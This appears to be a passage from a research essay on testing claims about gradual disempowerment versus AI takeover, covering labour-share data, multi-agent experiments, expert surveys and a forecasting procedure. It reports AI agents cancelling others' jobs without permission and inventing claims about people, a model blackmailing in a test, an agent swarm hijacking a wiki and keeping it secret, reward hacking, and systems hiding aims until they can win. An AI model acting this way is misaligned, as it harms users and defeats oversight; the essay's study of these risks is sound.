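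Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe directions of change, so anyone who wants to test their argument first has to turn those directions into probabilities and find an observation that the rival theory makes more or less likely than theirs does. If a believer and a sceptic both give a 95% chance to governments using more AI by 2030, seeing it happen won't help settle their disagreement.

### The labour share as a test

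The share of national income that goes to workers looks like a good first test of whether claims about structural risk can be falsified. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose economic influence as AI replaces their work, so this share should fall. Statisticians already measure it, and it could hold steady, which would contradict the prediction.

The labor share was falling before AI could have had much effect on it. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) describes a sustained decline since the 1980s in the United States, the major European countries and China. But Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as close to 60% for over a century, so investigators would need to agree on a starting trend before they could say whether AI had changed it.

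Economists have several explanations for the older decline. One is that firms moved labour-intensive work to countries with lower wages. American firms also raised their markups, the amount by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit, from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Another is that "superstar" firms, which pay a small share of their income in wages, have grown at the expense of others. Between 1967 and 2012, labour's share in the typical American manufacturing firm rose by 3 percentage points, while the share for manufacturing as a whole fell by 20.

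That last result suggests a better test. If AI is replacing workers, labour's share should fall within the firms that automate the most, not only across the economy as business moves to firms that always employed few people. Someone who believes in the economic part of gradual disempowerment should give this a high probability. If firms handed most of their tasks to AI and kept paying the same share in wages, that would count against the economic claim.

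Even a fall in labour's share of income caused by AI would be ambiguous. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that wages can rise while labour's share falls. For example, if an economy produces 100 and workers get 60% of it, they earn 60. If AI doubles output and their share drops to 40%, they earn 80. The paper estimates that in twelve industrialised economies labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, so new technology that lowered the share would raise pay. This assumes competitive markets and might not hold if the share fell because powerful firms were charging more.

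Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsher ending to gradual disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, and a milder one, in which they are comfortable but have little influence. Rising pay would count against only the harsher ending, so it wouldn't refute the whole theory. In the example, workers earn a third more than before but can buy a smaller share of what the economy can produce, and firms have more reason to please someone else.

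### Experiments with groups of agents

Another structural claim is that harm can come from the way agents interact, even when none of them is misused or faulty. Researchers can test this directly with AI systems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared giving each user their own AI agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve all users. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In each setting, the users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

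The separate agents did worse in all four. With the shared computing budget, agents based on Claude Opus 5 that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Agents that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, a smaller share of the agents ever acted. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% to 10%. When users ordered food or booked trips together, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

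This result could have gone the other way, and under some conditions it did. In the clinic, three instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised the Opus 5 agents' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. Adding a lead agent also helped with the computing budget, and groups of four and eight then beat the coordinator if the leader was told to put the most valuable work first. Paliskara and colleagues warn that when groups of agents form on their own, nobody may be in a position to appoint a leader.

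Only some of these failures look structural. An agent that waits because it thinks another will act may be reasonable by itself. But agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times in a typical run. In the food and travel setting, more than half of the runs with Claude agents included an invented claim about somebody. Those look like faults in the agents, which better training might remove.

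*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates structure from faulty agents more cleanly. Nine agents each chose where to send a job. The group could finish all eight available jobs only if at least six requests went to resource A and at least two to resource B. In one condition, every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions. In the other, the researchers took the same set of instructions and dealt them out so that the nine agents in each group saw nine different numbers. The results for a model called Sol were:

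| | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to A, out of 216 | 160 | 158 |
| Groups that finished all eight jobs, out of 24 | 0 | 9 |

The agents chose A about equally often in both conditions, but they were grouped differently. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, they reacted alike, so 17 groups sent everything to A and the other seven sent almost nothing there. Examining the agents one at a time would have revealed hardly any difference between the conditions. People who take a structural perspective have been making the same point about societies.

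Neither experiment is about humans losing control. The failures lasted for hours of simulated time, and an instruction or a leader often fixed them. The experiments support the general claim that interaction can cause harm that no single agent intends, but most sceptics of gradual disempowerment already accept that. They may even be mild evidence against a fast handover, because a firm that tries a team of agents and gets 30% of the possible result has a good reason to keep its staff for now.

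### What would count against structural claims

It is possible to do the same for other parts of the scenario. Each of these observations would be more surprising to someone who expects gradual disempowerment than to someone who doesn't:

| Structural claim | Observation that would count against it | Why the observation might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose income as AI replaces their work | Firms that automate most of their tasks still pay out the same share in wages | The jobs that remain may be temporary |
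| Competition punishes firms that keep people in charge | Firms that require human approval for major decisions keep their customers for ten years | The human approval may be a formality |
| States neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need | Governments that live mainly on taxes from AI companies respond to voters as much as before | Their institutions may be old and slow to change |
| People can't take back work they have handed over | A ministry returns a major task to human staff after years of automation, at a reasonable cost | One small ministry may be easier to reverse than a whole economy |
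| Rivals can't agree to hold back | Competing countries limit the use of AI in their armies and keep to the limit | Some of them may be cheating |

Suppose a believer gives a 20% chance that firms which require human approval will keep their customers, and a sceptic gives it 70%. If the firms keep them, the evidence favours the sceptic by 3.5 to 1. If they lose them, it favours the believer by about 2.7 to 1. Both have something to lose, which is what Popper wanted. (Forecasters can also use observations like these as early indicators, for which they need dates and thresholds.)

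The last column matters because someone who believes in structural risk can use it to explain away almost any evidence against it. Some of these explanations will be right. Human approval can become a formality, for example if a manager approves 400 decisions an hour. The remedy is to state beforehand what would count as a formality, perhaps a manager rejecting fewer than one decision in a thousand, and then to accept the result.

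Structural risk as a whole is harder to test than any of its parts, because a believer whose preferred path is ruled out can switch to another. They should still lower their total estimate. Suppose someone gives 6% to a catastrophe through the economy, 3% to one through culture and 3% to one through the state, and thinks no two can both happen. The total is 12%. If they learn that the economic path is impossible, the total should fall to about 6.4%, which is the remaining 6% divided by the 94% not ruled out. To stay at 12%, they would need a new reason to think the other paths are more likely. If they keep the same total without such a reason every time a path is ruled out, the critics are right that their belief in structural risk is unfalsifiable, though other people's may not be.

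### The same charge against takeover

Critics have also called takeover unfalsifiable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with strange aims that nobody chose, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, criticised the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

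Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how training shapes aims ought to predict something about existing AI systems, though they don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use these systems every day and mostly find them friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the systems to sound friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence of their aims. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same suspicion could apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, but without any sign of that, the theory isn't plausible.

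The book's supporting material does mention real misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues think these are more like human vices than alien ones. Blackmail supports the theory of strange aims only if it is more likely under that theory than under the theory that models pick up human motives from human writing, which isn't obvious.

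The friendliness of current models is also weak evidence against the theory of strange, hidden aims. Suppose today's models had a 90% chance of seeming friendly in ordinary use if that theory were true, and a 99% chance if training mostly works. Their friendliness would then favour the second theory by only 1.1 to 1. Similarly, the cookies are about equally likely to come from a kind colleague as from a careful poisoner. People eat them because they know very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the aims of systems more capable than humans, so the answer depends mainly on how plausible the theory of hidden aims was to begin with.

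One commenter on the essay defended the takeover argument by saying that a logical argument is a legitimate reason for concern, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, pointed out that no current model could take over or survive without people. A model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying, so the lack of attempts isn't evidence that its aims are good. S.K. also noted that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown a fascination with spirals, which is hard to explain with the theory of human motives. That is the right kind of evidence, but S.K. picked it after the fact, so it wasn't a risky prediction.

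Predicting that AI systems would cheat on their tasks wasn't very risky either. Another commenter on the essay noted that researchers had seen this years before Yudkowsky first wrote about "friendly AI". In 1998, two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for moving towards the goal without penalising it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. The warnings about cheating were correct, but a theory deserves little credit for predicting what experts already expected. Someone who predicts that some people will lose their jobs to AI, and then counts the layoffs as evidence for gradual disempowerment, is also giving a theory too much credit for an expected result.

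Barnett and colleagues make a testable claim of their own. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems are hard to control but can't defeat humanity, like Microsoft today, and they expect people to find and fix problems during it. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026, and that this stayed secret for weeks. Problems seem to be showing up before any system can take over, as Barnett and colleagues expected, but the secrecy counts slightly against their confidence that people will deal with them promptly.

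The two kinds of risk are hard to test at different stages. If a hostile system would wait until it could win, its good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence, and the first decisive test is the takeover itself. A handover would leave traces in wages, staffing and budgets for years, so people can test its early stages much sooner. But people could argue for decades about whether a handover had become permanent, while few would doubt that a takeover had happened.

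### Hard to test, but not therefore improbable

Suppose someone tosses a coin inside a sealed box and then melts the coin without looking. Nobody will ever find out whether it landed heads, but the chance that it did is still 50%. How likely a claim is depends on the world, not on whether people have the instruments or time to test it.

A vague claim is also at least as likely to be true as any precise version of it, so a critic who moves from "this is too vague to test" to "this probably won't happen" has made a mistake. A reader who is impressed that the vague claim has survived so long is mistaken too, because ten years without refutation is very weak evidence for a theory that nothing could have refuted.

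Poor testability does limit how confident anyone should be. Someone who initially gives gradual disempowerment a 5% chance and can't test it would need a strong argument to move to 90% or 0.01%, because they have no observations that would justify the change. The same limit applies to estimates of a takeover by a system that hides its aims until it can win.

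## What surveys and experiments on AI risk show

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on other subjects, such as car faults, flea bites and invented diseases. Some researchers have asked experts and the public about AI itself. These studies can't show that anyone's estimate is wrong, because nobody knows the right answer, but they can test particular predictions. For example, if vividness dominated people's judgement, experts should attribute much more of the risk to takeover scenarios than to slow ones, and people who have just read about extinction might care less about gradual harms.

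### How researchers divided the danger in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report a survey they sent in August 2020 to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and estimate the chance that each of these scenarios was what happened:

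| Scenario | Description |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
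| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

The survey also included an option for other scenarios. Of the scenarios it named, Part 1 of "What failure looks like" is the closest to gradual disempowerment, although the AI systems in it have the wrong goals.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18%, with 25% for "other". So as a group, these researchers did not think the best-known takeover story was much more likely than the rest. Clarke and colleagues point out that this story had nonetheless received far more scrutiny than any other scenario. This supports Olive's complaint about attention, though they gave no count of papers or hours.

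The means are close to 16.7%, the share each of the six options would get in an even split. If the researchers had mostly been counting options (partition dependence), the averages would look like this whatever they believed. But individual answers were far from even. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. In the simple formula for the pull towards equal shares, an answer can't fall below $\lambda/6$, even for a scenario the respondent thinks impossible, so an answer of 5% or less requires a $\lambda$ of 0.3 or less. For about three quarters of respondents, that rules out a pull as strong as the one found in students judging the NASDAQ (0.5), but not one like the decision analysts' (0.25).

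The weaker pull would make little difference here. With a $\lambda$ of 0.25, a reported mean of 15% corresponds to an average belief of about 14.4%, and a reported 18% to about 18.4%. The averages are close together mainly because the researchers' disagreements cancelled out. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Very few of the researchers individually considered the scenarios equally likely. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

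People usually give residual categories too little weight, but these respondents gave "other" a large share. Perhaps people who study a subject professionally more easily remember that a list is incomplete. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. The share could still have been too small, and it doesn't measure structural risk, since "other" also includes takeovers unlike the ones described in the survey.

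The wording affected the comparison in at least two ways. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to exclude from part 1 any case in which one of the two takeover scenarios also occurred, so a long handover that ended in a seizure counted as a takeover. The outcomes also differed, since people lose "some influence over the future" in part 1 but go extinct or lose all of it in part 2. A respondent could give part 1 a high share just because losing some influence is easier than losing everything.

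The shares also assume that an AI catastrophe happens, so they don't show how likely each scenario is overall. Two researchers might both give part 1 a 15% share, but if one thinks an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance and the other 40%, their estimates for part 1 are 0.3% and 6%. When a commenter used the results to compare the importance of different fields of work, Clarke advised against it because respondents were so uncertain and the scenarios overlapped.

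Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. A vivid story could have made a strong first impression that later faded. Clarke and colleagues suggest instead that respondents had learned of other scenarios that might come first. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is now mainly of historical interest because it came before ChatGPT and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*.

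### Questions that merge the two risks or leave one out

Some later surveys combine takeover and handover in one question. In 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These answers don't show which outcome respondents thought more likely, because someone who gives takeover 4% and handover 1% would answer about the same as someone who gives the reverse.

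*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers to a similar question from 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their comments show that they interpreted the question differently, so two people who expect the same future could give different answers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

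Forecasting studies tend to have the opposite problem. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1% and 2% if it is slow. These figures exclude a handover that leaves everyone alive and comfortable but powerless. They also exclude a bloodless takeover, but treating them as estimates of "AI risk" leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

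The same definition problem affects the institute's earlier study of why people disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes lengthy discussions among 22 forecasters and experts. The concerned group gave an existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. The term meant extinction or a collapse of population or output from which humanity never recovers. An economy that AI ran very productively without serving anyone in particular would fall outside that definition.

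The institute's 2026 panel did consider one slow political harm. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This is five times the figure for mass death by 2050. It does not mean that these experts give structural risk five times the weight, because countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, the two forecasts have different deadlines, and the question about authoritarianism does not require that AI cause the change.

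### Twenty-four risks on one scale

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or worldwide authoritarian rule that can't be undone. These are some of the average chances of catastrophe, first if nobody takes further measures against AI risks and then if governments and companies take practical, affordable ones:

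| Risk | No further measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The experts gave it about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as misaligned AI. This is some evidence against the idea that experts neglect dangers without a culprit, but the two categories may overlap. Under the definition of competitive dynamics, racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and a takeover by such a system could count under both headings. An MIT Sloan article about the study describes competitive dynamics as a condition that can intensify other risks.

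Another entry, loss of human agency, seems closer to the handover scenario. It covers delegating key decisions to AI, but also feeling disempowered or losing mental skills, so a high rating could reflect concerns much milder than a permanent loss of control. The five-year limit is a bigger problem, because a handover that takes twenty years would be only a quarter complete by then, and an expert who was sure it would happen could still rate the harm as minor.

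Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture these levels of harm for security risks than for gradual social and economic change. Consistent with this, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics received the same average severity rating, 3.49 out of 5, but experts gave competitive dynamics a lower chance of catastrophe. They may have found it harder to imagine competition killing a million people, but they may also have had good reason to think that competition usually does serious damage without reaching the top level. The gap could also be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. In addition, partly different groups of experts rated the two risks, with 120 of the 272 claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

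The response format may have raised all the figures. An even split of 100 points among five levels puts 20% on catastrophe. If answers were pulled towards that split with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25, an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would still give it 5%. In the study, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with practical measures in place. This is consistent with such a pull, but the experts may simply have believed that every risk was that dangerous. If the pull was equally strong for every risk, it would have shrunk the differences between them without changing their order. With the same $\lambda$, the gap of about 4.9 points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would correspond to a gap of about 6.5 points in what experts believe.

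Every expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, including risks outside their field. If each had picked three at random, every risk would have been on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks were on 26.8%, the highest share, followed by concentration of power on 23.5%. "Loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation slowly wears away people's shared picture of the world, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Experts can evidently worry about a harm that has no specific date and often no culprit.

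Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity, so they seem to have worried about this diffuse harm more than their own severity ratings would justify. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may be more salient, or that the severity scale misses something experts care about. If the first explanation is right, availability bias increased concern about a slow, familiar harm, as it might for the translator whose clients have left.

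### What the safety leaders would fund

The 59 people at the 2026 meeting also rated whether their community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for takeover by a misaligned AI system. It was +0.78 for takeover by humans who use AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 answered "more" or "much more" for that risk.

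These respondents therefore don't want to keep adding money for work on machine takeover regardless of what else is neglected. But the result doesn't show a preference for diffuse risks, because a dictatorship also has a culprit and usually a plot. One respondent gave human takeover a higher rating partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily. That is a sensible reason to fund work that depends on public support, but it also shows how a risk that makes a better story can receive more money from people who don't think it more probable.

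Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less, a split that is not visible in the averages. As a commenter noted, the question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every field to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another. The same commenter complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Where the next dollar should go also depends on what others already fund, so someone could give misaligned takeover a rating of −0.14 and still think it the largest danger.

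### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

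Hoes and Gilardi tested each effect in February or May 2024 and again in June with 4,800 new participants. Reading about catastrophe had these effects:

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
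| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few effects would probably look real by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two results in the first row and the first result in the second row were clearly different from zero. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed that standard and did not recur in the larger sample. In the Argentine study, farmers who heard a forecast of bad weather worried less about politics. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent effect of this kind, perhaps because both worries in their study concern AI.

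The experiments don't test whether a takeover story distracts people from gradual disempowerment. The immediate harms they covered, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, are much less severe than a permanent loss of control. Participants thought these harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe, but this is hardly a bias, since some of them have already happened. Participants could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. A minister with one bill to introduce or an editor with one front page does have to choose, and extinction could crowd out slower harms in those decisions even if readers became more concerned about both.

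Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is puzzling because existential risks include the end of humanity. This resembles the finding that fear is about the same for 1,000 deaths as for 100. Participants may also have understood "significant" as "important to me". Either way, a scale that can't distinguish human extinction from job losses is unlikely to detect a difference in severity between a takeover and a handover.

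Public opinion also doesn't fit the idea that films have made everyone overestimate sudden AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public gave a 35% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. People who imagine only robots would overlook these less dramatic causes and answer too low, so availability bias could still explain the public's lower estimate.

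Near and personal harms may also move people more than dramatic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. As with layoffs, though, people can worry about these harms without expecting humanity to lose control permanently.

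### Counting papers and money

A researcher interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarks that vivid stories make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. A count of publications could show whether researchers do talk about it more. The review by Bareis and colleagues comes closest to such a count, but its search terms favoured takeover, and it included only peer-reviewed papers in two academic databases. Bareis and colleagues themselves note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Davidson's and Greenblatt's criticisms of gradual disempowerment, for example, are both online posts.

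A better count would start from a fixed body of work, such as everything that twenty research organisations published in one year. Two people would read each item separately and record whether it dealt with a hostile system, a slow loss of human influence, both or neither. They should classify grants the same way instead of relying on funders' labels, because money for testing AI systems could reduce both risks, and a funder may choose the label that is easier to explain to its board.

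### Changing the route and keeping the ending

None of these researchers kept the ending of a scenario fixed while changing how people get there. Doing so would show much more directly whether a culprit or a date affects judgement. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and compares risks on seven dimensions, including intent and linearity. An experiment could vary two features, whether any system is hostile and how fast things happen:

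| | Three weeks | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI system | A system that has hidden its aims seizes control of ministries, banks and armies | A system that has hidden its aims gains influence over them a little at a time |
| No hostile AI system | In a financial panic, governments give AI systems emergency powers and then can't run anything without them | Firms and ministries hand over their work for ordinary commercial reasons |

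Each participant would read one of the four stories. All four would end with the same paragraph, set in 2060, in which people can never regain control but most live comfortably. The paragraph would also have to say that their living conditions stay the same afterwards, because readers might otherwise reasonably expect a hostile system to treat people worse later. Participants would then rate how bad the situation is from 2060 onwards. Since that situation is identical in every version, it would violate invariance if participants rated it as worse after the hostile or fast stories.

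Probability is harder to test, because the four routes are different events and may well have different probabilities. Here the experimenter would have to vary the amount of detail instead. Half the participants would read a plain version and half a version with the same steps but with names, places and scenes. Everyone who read about a given route would then answer the same question about it, such as how likely people are to lose control for good through a slow handover of any kind. Suppose the average answers were these:

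| | Plain version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden hostile takeover | 8% | 10% |
| Slow handover | 4% | 9% |

The gap between the routes falls from 4 points to 1, so most of it would seem to come from how hard the plain handover was to picture. If both estimates had risen by 2 points, vividness would not explain the gap. The experiment still couldn't show whether 4% or 9% is closer to the truth.

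To study how people would allocate resources, the experimenter could tell every participant that forecasters give the scenario a 5% chance and that a certain programme would halve that chance, then ask how much a government should pay for the programme. Because the probability, the ending and the benefit would be the same in both versions, a larger budget for the version with a hostile AI would be hard to justify. Each participant should see only one scenario, because people asked to divide a sum between two might split it evenly even if they preferred one.

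The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that extra detail raises estimates for handover by a fifth of a standard deviation more than it raises estimates for takeover. Hoes and Gilardi's first study was roughly that size, so this is feasible with the public. It is much less feasible with the researchers whose judgement matters most for how the field spends its money. If Clarke and colleagues had divided their 75 respondents into two groups, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Many of those respondents would also have recognised the stories.

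## Ways of comparing the two risks on equal terms

Someone who can't wait for an experiment with 3,100 people can structure their own estimates so that neither risk gets a higher estimate just because it has a better story or a longer list. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step targets an error that psychologists have measured, and researchers have tested several related methods.

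### A procedure in five steps

1. Define the outcome in words that fit both routes, and estimate its probability before reading any story. This records what the forecaster believed before a story made one route easier to imagine.
2. Read a takeover story and a handover story of the same length, with about as many steps, names and scenes in each. Then estimate the chance of losing control by any route of each kind. Matching the stories limits the advantage of the more vivid one, and asking about all routes prevents a comparison between one dated plot and a broad category.
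3. State a rule for mixed cases and count each case once. Otherwise a takeover that grows out of a handover raises both estimates.
4. Divide up the outcome with at least two lists of categories, and report how the answers move. This exposes partition dependence.
5. Add up the parts, compare the sum with the estimate from step 1, and revise until they agree. This catches estimates that rose only because a list or a story unpacked them.

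A good definition of the outcome leaves out who caused it and how fast it happened. For example, the outcome could be that by the end of 2060 people have permanently lost the ability to overrule AI systems on how the largest economies, governments and armies run. This would include both extinction and a comfortable life without influence. The deadline also matters, because a deadline of 2035 would by definition exclude nearly every handover that takes twenty years.

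### The two stories with numbers

Suppose a forecaster gives this outcome a 12% chance. After reading the takeover and handover stories, they give takeover by any route 9%, handover by any route 7% and anything else 3%. These add up to 19%, which is more than their original 12%.

Some of the excess is double counting. The forecaster had included the same 3% under both takeover and handover, for cases like the army whose software locks out its last officers after a long handover. They now adopt a rule that counts such a case as a takeover if people could still have recovered most of their influence the day before the seizure, and as a handover otherwise. They think recovery was still possible in two thirds of these cases, so 2 points stay with takeover and 1 with handover. That leaves 8% for takeover, 5% for handover and an overall sum of 16%. If every seizure counted as a takeover, the figures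 would be 9% for takeover and 4% for handover, so the forecaster should publish the rule along with the numbers.

Next, the forecaster supposes that people have lost control and divides 100% among the possible causes, using the same rule for mixed cases. One list of causes has three entries, and the other has five because it splits the handover into the economy, culture and the state.

| Cause | Three entries | Five entries |
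|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 45% | 41% |
| Handover | 35% | 43% in total |
| Anything else | 20% | 16% |

Takeover leads on one list and handover on the other. Handover fills a third of the shorter list and three fifths of the longer one, so the simple formula for the pull towards equal shares gives an estimate of how strong that pull is:

$\lambda=\dfrac{43\%-35\%}{60\%-33.3\%}=0.3$

The same formula then gives the share that the forecaster would have reported without any pull:

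$b=\dfrac{35\%-0.3\times33.3\%}{1-0.3}\approx36\%$

The correction gives 50% for takeover and 14% for anything else. It assumes that the longer list only added entries. If seeing "culture" on its own line reminded the forecaster of a real danger, part of the rise is new thinking, and they shouldn't remove it.

They still have to reconcile 12% with 16%. The higher figure isn't automatically the mistake, because "any route" may have brought too little to mind at the start. The forecaster asks what they learned from the stories. They had never considered that an army might become unable to move fuel without its software, and this still seems possible after some thought, so they raise the total to 14%. They can't name a new reason for the other 2 points, which seem to have come from the scene where the system breaks into power networks, so they drop them. Dividing 14% in the corrected shares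 gives the last column:

| | After the stories | After the rule for mixed cases | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Handover | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Anything else | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Sum of the parts | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| Direct estimate of the whole | 12% | 12% | 14% |

The forecaster should also publish the uncorrected estimates, which are 6.3% for takeover and 4.9% for handover with the shorter list, and 5.7% and 6.0% with the longer one. A reader who saw only 7% and 5% would think the ranking was more certain than it is.

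### Making the numbers add up

A computer could make the final revision without anyone giving reasons for it. One simple rule moves every number by the same amount until the parts sum to the whole. If the whole is 12% and the three parts are 8%, 5% and 3%, which sum to 16%, the rule raises the whole by 1 point to 13% and lowers each part by 1 point, to 7%, 4% and 2%.

There is some evidence that this kind of repair improves accuracy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistics about four tribes and some facts about a detained person, and asked how likely the person was to belong to each tribe. The statistics determined the right answers. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. A lone forecaster would gain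 less, because part of that improvement came from averaging.

Some of the analysts had also learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies recommend. Analysts put the hypotheses side by side in a table and score how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Those who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't, even though it seems ideal for treating two risks equally.

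One likely reason is that the method counts only the evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis fits four pieces of evidence very well and conflicts strongly with a fifth, while another conflicts mildly with one piece and neither fits nor conflicts with the rest. The method ranks the second higher. A vague account of structural risk would therefore do well in such a table because little evidence conflicts with it.

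### Separate writers and estimators

American insurers already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. A federal programme asked them to imagine a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency would publish the updated total, and the writers would start on another story.

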